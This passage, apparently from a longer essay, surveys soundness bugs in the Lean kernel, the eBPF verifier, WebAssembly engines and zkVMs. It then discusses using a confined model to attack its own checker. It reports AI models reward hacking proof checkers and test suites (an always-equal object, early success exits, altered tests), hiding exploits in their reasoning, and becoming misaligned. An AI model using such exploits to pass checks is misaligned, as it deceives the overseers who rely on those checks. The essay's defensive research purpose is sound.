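Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to attack Lean and reported three more ways to prove False. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September 14, describes two bugs in the kernel and one in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. Each attack needs a deliberately constructed input. According to the notes, the bugs therefore matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, as a gatekeeper does.

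One of the kernel bugs came from the way the kernel cached equality results. The kernel constantly has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never confirms a false equality, but it sometimes fails to confirm a true one. For example, it might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored equal expressions in groups, so once A, B and C were in the same group, it also accepted that A equals C.

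That result is correct, but the kernel's results now depended on which equalities it had already checked. A crafted input exploited this to create a recursion rule that did not match its own type, and derived False from there. A tester who checked whether each confirmed equality was true would have found no errors. The developers replaced the groups with a record of which pairs the kernel has compared. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from this bug, and nanoda caught both.

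The other kernel bug concerned the separation between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must not let anyone extract arbitrary data from a proof. For example, you can prove that a number below 10 exists by giving 3 or by giving 7. Lean treats the two proofs as equal, so if you could extract the numbers, you could prove that 3 = 7.

The kernel has a guard against this, which runs only when the kernel recognizes an expression as a proof. The kernel could not determine whether some strange expressions were proofs, and it treated them as non-proofs instead of rejecting them. The guard therefore never ran, and an attacker could extract the data. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, but the developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug. They also found and repaired a copy of the faulty check in another part of the kernel.

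This is more worrying for gatekeepers than the Collatz proof, because one mistake fooled both checkers, although different people had written them in different languages. Kumar's attack on two checkers needed a bug in each. An optimizing generator would learn to use shared bugs, even if they are rare. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a Hindustan Times article on AI-written proofs, reassured readers that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another, which may be true of most bugs.

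The runtime bug resembles the overflow that AFuzz found in Google's V8. Lean counts the references to each object so that it can reuse the object's memory when none remain. The counter had 32 bits, and an attacker with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could make it overflow. Lean would then reuse memory that the kernel still needed, and the attacker could use this to prove False. Checkers that don't run on Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were not vulnerable.

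Counting the Collatz bug, an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped proofs based on three of these four bugs, and lean4lean would probably have stopped those based on the fourth. But they might not have stopped a proof that combined bugs. Before the July repair, the official kernel and lean4lean both skipped the same value in nested types, and an attacker could probably have put an expression there that nanoda wrongly accepted because of its bug with proofs and data. All three checkers would then have accepted the same false proof, even with the projection bug already fixed.

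The developers added several precautions in the same release. The kernel now checks the recursion rules it generates and limits the size of the numbers it computes. Lean's trusted base already included GMP, an external library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Lean now requires a newer version of GMP because older versions have bugs that can make Lean unsound in rare cases.

### Bugs outside the kernel

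Some false proofs that Lean displays as correct don't involve a kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an error that the security company found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. According to its logical definition, the function should return an empty text when the starting position is extremely distant, but the compiled version returned the whole text.

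Lean allows a proof to run compiled code and use the result. By evaluating the same expression with and without compiled code, Trail of Bits "proved" first that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then Fermat's Last Theorem. But a proof that uses compiled code depends on an extra axiom, which appears when the user lists the proof's axioms. A gatekeeper that permits only Lean's three standard axioms would therefore reject it, while permitting the extra axiom would add the whole compiler to the gatekeeper's trusted base. After the report, the developers merged a fix for the memory error in about three hours and removed the remaining mismatch in five days.

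In October, the developers made it easier to check a proof with several kernels. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes a command that exports a finished project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. A stricter mode also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two new checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs about their correctness. This mode also adds a variant of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, a sensible response to bugs like the one in the reference counter.

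In *Riemann con leche*, written in December, Breitner (2026) called the year's discoveries of soundness bugs a short spike after many years in which people had found very few. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without explicit instructions to do so. He was writing about agents that choose to cheat. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek's prover chose to cheat when it skipped the kernel, but a gatekeeper has to stop a false proof whether or not the cheating is deliberate.

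### Checking the Riemann Hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a central open problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with Claude's help, was 17 million lines long. It was too long for anyone to read, and the Lean community had to decide whether to trust it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded the checks as they finished that day. The exported proof was about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a recent version of con-leche accepted it after just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 compiled files, although five initially hit its step limit and had to be rerun with a higher one. The official kernel had replayed every compiled file but was still checking the export.

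The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. By then the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers had accepted the export. Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche had each confirmed that the theorem was exactly the statement in Lean's main mathematics library. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. The checkers read only this file, so they never ran code from the submission.

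These checks address most of the weaknesses that attackers had exposed since January. Alpöge's library used Lean 4.33.1, which came out before the release with Selsam's three fixes, so the newer kernels' checks of the export are stronger evidence than a successful compilation. The checks were less independent than one would expect from the number of programs, though, because Claude helped find the proof and also wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The dozens of independent compilations and the separately written nanoda reduce that concern considerably.

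The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined to check the proof because they did not support one of the types it used. Sutherland distinguishes this from a rejection on his page, and his Comparator settings name only the checkers that can process the proof. Leaving out the others was reasonable for a public result that many experts were examining. A gatekeeper should not choose its checkers this way, because a generator could include an unusual type to exclude the checker it can't fool. The gatekeeper should treat a declined check as a rejection until its operators have updated the checker, even if a valid proof has to wait.

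## Testing interpreters of restricted formats

A gatekeeper for a restricted format usually has to run what the generator wrote, whereas the kernels of Lean and Rocq only read a proof. The gatekeeper must guarantee that an accepted program has only the permitted effects and does not, for example, read memory that belongs to someone else or run forever.

A validator often reads the submitted program first and rejects it if it breaks the format's rules. An interpreter then carries out the instructions one by one, or a compiler translates them into machine code. This saves time because the interpreter can skip any test that the validator has already made. But if the interpreter reads the program differently from the validator, a program that passed validation may still break the rules when it runs.

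A hypothetical format prevents loops by allowing only forward jumps. Each jump instruction stores its distance in one byte, which the validator reads as a number from 0 to 255 and the interpreter reads as a number from −128 to 127. Someone submits a program of 300 instructions with a jump of 255 near the start. The validator accepts it because a forward jump of 255 lands inside the program. The interpreter reads the same byte as −1, so it goes back one instruction, reaches the jump again and never stops.

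Both ways of reading a byte are common, and each piece of software is consistent on its own. Five validators that all read the byte the first way would agree, so comparing them would not reveal that the program receiving the output reads it the second way. Testers therefore have to compare the checker with the program that consumes the outputs it accepts, as well as with other checkers.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

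eBPF, the successor to the packet filter in Necula's comparison, lets users load small programs into the core of Linux. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, divide the process into three stages. The verifier (a validator, in the terms used above) decides whether to admit a program, a compiler translates it into machine code, and at run time the result works with the operating system's own data.

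Because the verifier can't try every input, it follows the possible paths through the program and records which values each register (a slot that holds one number) could contain. It uses these records to decide, for example, whether a memory access stays in bounds, one of the conditions listed in the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*. The verifier may reject a safe program if the recorded set of values is too large, or admit an unsafe one if the set leaves out a value that occurs when the program runs.

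The second kind of error is typically silent, as noted in the slides for *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025). One remedy is to watch programs after the verifier admits them. *Finding Correctness Bugs in eBPF Verifier* (2024) presents BVF, a tool that generates programs likely to pass the verifier and then checks for errors when they run. BVF found 11 previously unknown vulnerabilities, six of which were errors in the verifier's reasoning.

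BVF can expose a verifier error only if the admitted program does something visibly wrong. Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, found a way to expose one even when the program is harmless. One of their test programs stores −1 in memory, loads it into register r1, and sets register r2 to 1 if r1 is negative and to 0 otherwise. The verifier correctly admitted this program, but it converted −1 to an unsigned 32-bit number and recorded r1 as 4,294,967,295. It therefore calculated that r2 would be 0, when it would be 1.

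Sun and Su's tool, SEV, found the error in three steps:

1. It ran the admitted program and recorded the real values, r1 = −1 and r2 = 1.
2. It built a second program that does the same thing and then multiplies the two registers. If the product is −1, the second program performs a forbidden operation.
3. It submitted the second program to the verifier. A correct verifier has to reject it, because the first run showed that the product can be −1. The faulty verifier calculated 4,294,967,295 × 0 = 0, concluded that the program would never reach the forbidden operation, and accepted it.

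This method doesn't need a specification of the verifier or access to its internal records, because the verifier's own verdict is enough to show the mistake. The method reduced the number of programs SEV could test by only 1.6 percent. It can still miss errors, mainly because it starts from programs the verifier has accepted, and SEV's program generator may not produce enough variety.

In one month SEV found 15 bugs in a verifier of about 20,000 lines. Twelve were soundness bugs and three caused wrong rejections. Six were in the code that calculates ranges of values. Other researchers had reported that this code was formally verified for Linux 5.19, but Sun and Su found bugs in that version that the verification tool had missed because the conditions it checked were incomplete. They found none in a separate component of about 200 lines that researchers had also proved correct.

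Chaignon, an eBPF developer, proposed in 2025 to build the comparison into Linux. The kernel would save the value ranges the verifier computed at certain points, and the interpreter or compiled code would issue a warning if a real value fell outside them. This compares validator and consumer directly, although the first version covers only plain numbers, not pointers. A gatekeeper could leave such a check on after testing and have it stop the program instead of issuing a warning.

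A run-time check doesn't identify which rule the verifier got wrong. In *eBPF Misbehavior Detection*, Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues therefore compare the verifier with a written specification of what it should accept. This also reveals safe programs that the verifier rejects, which a run-time check can't catch because they never run.

Years of fuzzing don't seem to have found all the verifier's bugs. General and specialized fuzzers had already tested it intensively when BVF and SEV found new ones, and both tools succeeded because they had a better way to recognize a wrong acceptance. By comparison, Buzzer, an earlier fuzzer built for eBPF, had found two vulnerabilities as of a 2024 overview at the Linux Plumbers Conference. These totals come from different tools and different amounts of work, so they aren't evidence of whether the underlying errors are becoming rarer.

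Language models have since found many more, including the 100-odd verifier bugs in Anthropic's study, though some of those may not be false acceptances. New checking code also introduces errors. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 previously unknown bugs in an unverified proof checker that researchers had built to help the eBPF verifier accept more safe programs.

### A verified reference for WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browsers and servers use to run untrusted code. A validator checks the types of the instructions in a program, and an engine such as Wasmtime then compiles the program to machine code. The format has a full mathematical specification that determines what most programs should do.

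Watt, Trela and colleagues (2023) turned this specification into a test oracle in *WasmRef-Isabelle*. They wrote a WebAssembly interpreter in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved that it follows a formal version of the specification. Wasmtime's developers adopted the interpreter for continuous fuzzing. Both Wasmtime and the verified interpreter run each program the fuzzer generates, and the developers investigate any difference in the results.

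Wasmtime's developers had earlier tried the official reference interpreter and given up because it was far too slow. The interpreter's maintainers chose not to speed it up because they wanted its code to stay close to the text of the specification. WasmRef-Isabelle has been proved to agree with the specification, so its code can be faster without resembling that text. It runs about as fast as an unoptimized build of Wasmi, an interpreter used in industry.

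When Wasmtime and the verified interpreter disagree, the fault is almost certainly in Wasmtime. The exceptions are errors in the formal specification and the few results that WebAssembly deliberately leaves open, such as the exact bits of some undefined floating-point values. Running valid programs doesn't test the validator, so the tester also has to submit invalid programs and compare the verdicts.

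The evaluation of WasmRef-Isabelle shows that a verified interpreter can be fast enough for industrial fuzzing, so a gatekeeper's designers could reasonably write one along with the format. Because the evaluation focuses on speed, it can't show whether errors in Wasmtime have become rarer. It also predates the language-model searches of 2025 and 2026.

### Zero-knowledge virtual machines

With a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), the untrusted party, called the prover, runs the program and hands over the output with a short cryptographic proof that the program produced it. The recipient checks the proof without repeating the computation. Blockchain companies use zkVMs to secure large sums of money, so errors in zkVMs attract well-funded attackers.

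The prover records every intermediate value of the run. A system of equations, called constraints, is supposed to hold only if each recorded step follows the rules of the instruction set. The instruction set is usually RISC-V, a public standard for processors. The constraints serve as the validator, and if one is missing, a prover can get a false record accepted.

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, describe a case from a zkVM called OpenVM. Some instructions contain a 12-bit number, which the constraints represent in two parts:

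number = low part + 256 × high part.

An honest prover represents 4,095 as 255 + 256 × 15. The high part should always be below 16, but OpenVM didn't check this. A dishonest prover could replace 15 with 31, and the machine would then calculate with 8,191, a number that doesn't appear in the program. An honest prover never makes this substitution, so no number of honest runs will reveal the problem, and the tester has to imitate a dishonest prover to find it.

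*ARGUZZ* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents the first fuzzer that does this for zkVMs. The fuzzer generates a random computation and rewrites it into an equivalent one, for example by swapping the terms of a sum. It merges both into one program that reports success if their results match, so the tester knows the right output in advance. A crash or a mismatch in an honest run indicates a bug. The fuzzer then repeats the run but changes one instruction as the prover executes it, and lets the wrong value affect everything that follows. If the program now reports a mismatch and the unmodified verifier still accepts the proof, the constraints are too weak.

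In the zkVM Risc Zero, Arguzz changed a step that calculated the remainder of 7 divided by 5. It replaced the 5 with the other operand, 7, which gave a remainder of 0. The verifier accepted the proof because, with a constraint missing, it could not distinguish the two operands. Risc Zero's developers paid a $50,000 bounty for finding the bug, which earlier security audits had missed.

Arguzz found eleven bugs in three of the six zkVMs tested. Eight were wrong rejections, found in honest runs. The other three were soundness bugs, or false acceptances, which Arguzz found only by introducing deliberate faults.

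### Aiming the faults

Arguzz chooses its faults largely at random, but a real run can contain millions of recorded values. In November 2026, Wen and colleagues presented BEAK, which targets its faults at specific requirements. They listed 60 requirements that RISC-V and the proof method impose on these machines, such as the limit on the high part of a number. For each one, BEAK builds programs that exercise the requirement, detects the step where it applies, and alters the record at that step. BEAK also favours programs that trigger new combinations of requirements over programs that reach new code, because code coverage is a poor guide to logic errors.

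Wen and colleagues tested BEAK on 37 known bugs in six zkVMs, with five 24-hour runs on each system. BEAK found 25, while Arguzz found 5 with the same budget and a simple fuzzer found 3. Arguzz's score is surprisingly low, since it had already reported 11 of the 37 bugs. But its original search lasted months, so the time limit probably explains part of the gap.

Nine of the 37 were errors in running the program, and BEAK found all nine even with its guidance switched off. The other 28 were missing constraints. BEAK found 16 of these with guidance and none without it.

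When the researchers pooled the five runs, all 25 of the bugs BEAK found had appeared within 24 minutes of testing on each system. The rest of each 24-hour run added no more, although 12 known bugs remained. Five of these would have required BEAK to change several values together, and the other seven involved structures specific to particular systems, which the general list of requirements didn't cover. BEAK found every known bug in three of the systems but only two of the nine in SP1, another widely used zkVM. A long period without new findings can therefore mean that the attacker has run out of new kinds of tests to try while the checker still has bugs.

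BEAK also found 14 previously unknown bugs in four of the six systems, and the developers have fixed all of them. Three of the bugs broke the same rule, that the register x0 must always contain zero. Three teams had made this mistake separately in unrelated code, much as several developers of Lean checkers had made errors with nested types.

zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a different approach, which runs the same program on several zkVMs and on Spike, a trusted simulator of a RISC-V processor. The standard requires a machine to stop with an error if a program jumps to an address that isn't a multiple of four. OpenVM, Pico and SP1 all carried on, so comparing only those three would have shown no disagreement. The comparison with Spike exposed the error. Later stages refused to certify the result in each case, so this mistake did not lead to a false acceptance.

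zkvmBlast found seven new bugs, three that prevented valid programs from being proved and four in how the machines ran programs. It found no new soundness bugs, although it did reproduce a known one. All seven were in OpenVM, Pico and SP1, the three systems in which Arguzz had found nothing.

One of the wrong rejections that zkSecurity discusses was in a version of SP1 whose core other teams had formally verified. Their proof covered soundness, but not whether every valid run can be proved. Such a bug could stop a whole blockchain network. A gatekeeper can usually tolerate a wrong rejection better, unless people depend on the output arriving on time.

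Attackers may also bypass the parts that these fuzzers test. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports that six proof systems had the same flaw in the cryptography around the constraints. The verifier calculates its challenges to the prover from the data it has received, and this calculation should always include the claimed inputs and outputs. These systems left some of them out, so an attacker could get a false claim accepted without breaking any constraint. BEAK covers only the constraints and the code that runs programs, so it would not test for this flaw.

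Fuzzing of zkVMs began too recently to show a long-term trend. Arguzz's tests started in March 2025, and later tools have kept finding bugs in the same systems, so there is no sign yet that the bugs are running out. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) presents ZEBRA, a tool that either produces a counterexample or certifies that a limited range of inputs contains no violations. A clean result from ZEBRA is therefore more informative than one from a fuzzer, which gives no such guarantee even for a small range.

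Language models found serious bugs in zero-knowledge software in 2026. Sun's *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (2026) reports that an AI auditor working from a general prompt found a soundness bug in a system securing $400 million and confirmed it by forging a proof. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes a critical bug in an OpenVM library, though not in the proof system itself. Both reports come from the auditors' developers, who have a reason to publicize successes more than failed searches. The reports show that the models can find such bugs, but not how many they miss.

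### Harder to harden than a proof kernel

The software that enforces a restricted format can be much larger than a proof assistant, even though the format looks simpler. Chen and colleagues collected 2,766 eBPF flaws from repair records, public vulnerability databases and syzbot, an automated fuzzing service. They attribute 520 to the verifier, 222 to the compiler and 1,851 to run time, with the rest in supporting software outside the operating system's core. Most of the flaws are probably not false acceptances. But a gatekeeper that runs accepted programs has to trust the verifier, the compiler and the run-time stage, so most of the flaws in this collection would remain even if the verifier were perfect. Only 130 of the records came from syzbot, although fuzzers may also have prompted some of the recorded repairs.

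New features keep adding code that nobody has attacked yet. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025) traces the history of the part of the eBPF verifier that skips a path if it resembles one already found safe. Developers introduced this part in September 2014 and were still replacing its supporting analyses in September 2025. Two of SEV's 15 bugs were in it. Lean's kernel also changes, but its users can add new mathematics without changing the logic it implements, whereas an interpreter's users often want new instructions.

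They also want speed. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025), from the Ethereum Foundation, describes how developers cut the time needed to prove a block of transactions from 16 minutes to 16 seconds before turning to security. Faster designs often drop repeated checks or spread one operation over several components, and each such change adds another way for two parts of the system to become inconsistent. Developers of proof kernels face some of this pressure too, as the bug in Lean's cache of equality results showed.

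A gatekeeper's designers can avoid much of the difficulty by giving up speed. They can keep the instruction set fixed, do without a compiler, and have a plain interpreter repeat the validator's safety checks at run time. In the invented format with one-byte jumps, an interpreter that blocked backward jumps would have stopped the loop despite the validator's mistake. This approach would suit a program that runs occasionally better than a controller that has to react within milliseconds.

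Repeating the checks doesn't help if the format's rules omit something important. *Heimdall* (2026) describes an AI system that used Claude Opus 4.6 to find nine bugs in existing eBPF programs, all of which the verifier accepts. The worst bug leaked about four kilobytes of neighbouring operating-system memory each time the program handled a file name. The verifier could check that the copied data fitted into its destination, but it couldn't determine where the file name ended. A second verifier with the same rules would have accepted the program too, so testers also need to look for harmful programs that the rules allow.

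## Whether the confined model should test its own gatekeeper

Researchers have attacked checkers by hand, with fuzzers, and with whichever language models they had. The operators of a gatekeeper could also ask the generator to look for holes in its own confinement. A generator that is rewarded for accepted outputs will tend to find them anyway.

A checker only has to withstand the outputs of the generator it confines, not every conceivable attacker. When that generator attacks the checker in testing, it tends to try the same tricks and overlook the same things as it will after deployment, so its search covers much of what the checker will face. Operators also have access to the generator before deployment, so they can give it the checker's source code and tell it to cheat.

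OpenAI already does something similar with its language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that the company trained against its own GPT models. The attacker did much better than human testers, though people may still think of kinds of attack it doesn't try. For a proof checker, the closest example is Selsam's audit of Lean with OpenAI's internal models.

### Training as an unplanned test

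Reinforcement learning against a checker already searches for the checker's bugs, even if nobody intends it to. DeepSeek's prover is the best-known case. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), at least three of the proofs that DeepSeek claimed on two standard benchmarks relied on the Lean bug. The proofs used a command called "apply?", which normally searches the library for a theorem that would finish the proof. Lean users noticed the problem only after DeepSeek published its results.

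*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes a model of the same name from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that the share of passing proofs surged around the 80th training step. The surge alerted the developers to a flaw in their checking program. The program tested whether Lean accepted the file and whether the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem, including commands and helper definitions. A sudden surge is a useful warning, although an exploit that works on only a few theorems wouldn't cause one.

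GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify under that pseudonym, told other Lean users in *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025) that this kind of training rewards a model for breaking the proof checker but doesn't alert anyone when it succeeds. Developers should therefore assume that the checker has bugs and design the training to reveal them.

One proposal was to plant false statements, called canaries, among the training problems, so that an accepted proof of one reveals a bug. Developers can also plant a statement and its negation and see whether the model "proves" both. This works even for open problems, where nobody knows which is true.

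Jason Rute doubted that this would work as well with language models as with older theorem provers. A language model might not try to prove a blatantly false statement, but it might try to prove a less obvious one. Rute suspected that the "apply?" trick had looked like a legitimate step in the DeepSeek model's reasoning. Good canaries should therefore resemble the real problems. Developers could take a known theorem, make its bound slightly too strong, and prove that the altered version is false before using it.

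The number of canaries also matters. If a model uses an exploit on 1 percent of the false statements it attempts, 300 canaries have about a 95 percent chance of revealing it. If the model uses the exploit on one in 10,000, 300 canaries will miss it about 97 percent of the time.

GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard a model caught by a canary and start again, they may select models that exploit the checker only on other problems. Penalizing the model could have the same effect. It seems safer to neither reward nor penalize the model for canaries, and to pause training after an accepted canary until someone repairs the checker.

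Another proposal was to have a second model read the accepted proofs without access to Lean. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Both flagged the "apply?" line in one of DeepSeek's false proofs. But they also rejected a proof that had passed the proof checkers, because they couldn't follow its condensed commands. A model used this way can pick out proofs for closer inspection, but it shouldn't make the final decision.

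Rute questioned GasStationManager's assumption that a checker will always have bugs. If the checker's code was short and heavily inspected, Rute expected few further problems unless a model found a true kernel bug or did "some really crazy thing". AI-assisted attackers found several kernel bugs in 2026, so GasStationManager's assumption now looks safer.

### A deployed generator can search for longer

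Operators may test a checker for a few weeks, while the deployed generator may send it outputs for years. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a particular bug. Testers who make 50,000 attempts will miss it about 95 percent of the time, and a generator that makes five million attempts will find it more than 99 percent of the time. The chance that testing misses the bug and the deployed generator then finds it is about 94 percent.

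That chance is much lower if the testers make as many attempts as the deployed generator will. If m is the chance that one such search misses the bug, the chance that the testers miss it and the deployed generator finds it is m(1 − m), which is never more than 25 percent. This assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, so further training of the generator raises the chance.

Operators can make up for a shorter search by making each attempt more productive. They can give the attacker the checker's source code and reward it only for false acceptances, whereas the deployed generator spends most of its effort on useful outputs. They should also repeat the test whenever they retrain the generator.

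Testing the checker with a stronger model can show what retraining might add, since Anthropic's newer models found far more logic bugs than its older ones. If the developer has no model stronger than the generator, it could train a copy of the generator specifically to attack the checker, much as OpenAI trained GPT-Red.

### Shared blind spots

Using the generator to attack the checker, repair it and judge the results creates another problem. If the model misunderstands a rule, it may misapply it at every stage. Zhong and colleagues used one model as both attacker and fixer, which is convenient but does not remove this risk.

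Language models make many of the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if wrong answers were chosen at random. Among 349 models on another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. On the second set, the rate of agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after controlling for developer and architecture.

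Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, because two good models will often agree simply by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, suppose two models each answer 80 percent of five-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 percent of the questions and they would choose the same wrong answer on 1 percent, so they would agree on 65 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 79 percent, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with capability.

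They also found, after correcting for accuracy, that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate. A gatekeeper's operators should therefore avoid using a model closely related to the fixer to review the fixer's patches.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Choosing a model from another company evidently helps less than one might hope.

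All three studies measured wrong answers, not missed bugs. An attacker can run its attempts against the checker and learn from the results, which should correct some of its misunderstandings. The hardening experiment by Zeng and colleagues gives a little direct evidence. After an OpenAI model hardened the Terminal Bench graders, the success rates of attackers with source access fell by 33 percentage points for another OpenAI model, 36 for Claude Opus 5 and 43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If models from the same developer had very similar blind spots and strengths, one would expect the OpenAI attacker's rate to fall the most, not the least. But the experiment compared only three attackers, and they differ in strength.

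A blind spot that the attacker shares with the generator does less harm than one it shares with the fixer, because the generator can't deliberately exploit a bug it can't find. However, retraining may remove the blind spot, and reinforcement learning can reward an exploit that the model finds by chance.

### Bugs the generator does not report

A generator may find more bugs than it reports. It might stop early, leave findings out of its summary, or have learned in training that a reported bug soon stops earning rewards. Operators need a way to detect missing findings, whichever explanation is right.

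The simplest precaution is to log every file the attacker sends to the checker and to use false goals, such as 0 = 1. Any accepted proof of a false goal then counts as a finding, whether or not the attacker mentions it. A bug the attacker has found can stay hidden only if the attacker never tries it.

The model's written reasoning is less dependable. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes models whose reasoning often hid or disguised exploits when the instructions prohibited them. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found that some models cheated while their reasoning described an honest solution. This happened more often when the training included a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

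Operators can measure how hard the generator is trying by planting known bugs, say 20, in copies of the checker and counting how many it reports. If it reports four and a weaker model reports 12, its failure to find bugs in the real checker is very little evidence that the checker is sound. If it reports 18, it can find bugs of that kind and probably made a serious effort.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses a related method, building loopholes into games such as Wordle so that every use of one can be detected. Models sometimes used the loopholes even when their instructions forbade it. The method measures whether models exploit loopholes, not whether they report them, but it shows how known loopholes can replace a judge's opinion.

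A high score on planted bugs is weaker evidence than a low one. The generator may have seen the original source of a public proof checker during training, so it could recognize the planted changes and report only those. Planted bugs also tend to be kinds that people already know about. Operators can make the planted bugs harder to recognize by making many harmless changes to the code around each one.

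### Side effects of training on exploits

Practice at fooling checkers may change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in the company's own training environments, in an experiment that Golechha and colleagues describe and partly reproduce. The researchers told models about exploits, either in the prompt or through additional training documents. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where three exploits worked:

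- create an object that claims to equal everything, so every comparison succeeds
- end the program with a success code before the tests run
- alter the test software so that it reports a pass.

Models that learned the exploits also became misaligned in unrelated situations. They showed harmful behaviour that nobody had trained or asked for, such as pretending to share their developers' aims and sabotaging safety research. The most reliable countermeasure was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the exploits as acceptable. The model still learns the exploits, but it becomes much less misaligned in other situations.

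Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment on four open models and got less consistent results. When the prompt described exploits, every model learned to cheat in most configurations. Misalignment rates averaged 4.0 to 6.4 percent in the four runs with the most extreme examples, and 5.7 to 12.8 percent in the runs that learned from documents alone. In one run, the rate reached 65 percent in a scenario where the model could get a colleague into trouble by inventing evidence. But the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed little increase in misalignment when it learned from the prompt. The rates were too low and uncertain to show whether inoculation prompting helped.

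In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests until it cheated nearly every time. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the five cheating runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with inoculation prompts scored about as low as runs that never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents claiming that exploits help developers find and repair weaknesses. This is also the argument for testing a gatekeeper with its generator. The model went on to describe exploits favourably, even when challenged. Yet it learned to cheat faster, and its misalignment scores after reinforcement learning rose to between 0.37 and 0.55. A model's approval of the testing programme is therefore poor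 evidence of how exploit training will affect it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculation prompting can leave misalignment that appears only when a later prompt resembles the one from training, even if the later prompt means the opposite. The effect persisted but was smaller when they fine-tuned a model on its own outputs, which is closer to reinforcement learning. An instruction not to exploit the checker could conceivably trigger this misalignment.

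By contrast, *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small models exploited a loophole almost every time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out the hidden triggers that Dubiński and colleagues looked for.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The paper's method replaces the English inoculation prompt with an artificial word that users can't type. In one test on a model trained to give reckless sports advice, this cut misaligned answers to the typed English prompt from 32 to 0.1 percent. But the method hides the behaviour instead of removing it. On another model, an automated search that used the model's weights brought much of it back.

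Standard tests may also miss early signs of misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI fine-tuned on exploits. The model gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but internal activity linked to a "toxic persona" increased.

Operators can best protect a gatekeeper by not training the model they will deploy to find exploits. Asking the generator to attack a checker doesn't change the generator's weights. If operators want a more skilled attacker, they can train a copy and never deploy it. The copy will no longer search exactly as the generator does, but it should find more bugs. The side effects of training a model on exploits are a stronger objection to ordinary reinforcement learning against a weak checker, because there the model that learns the exploits is the one people intend to use.

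### Whether published exploits teach later models

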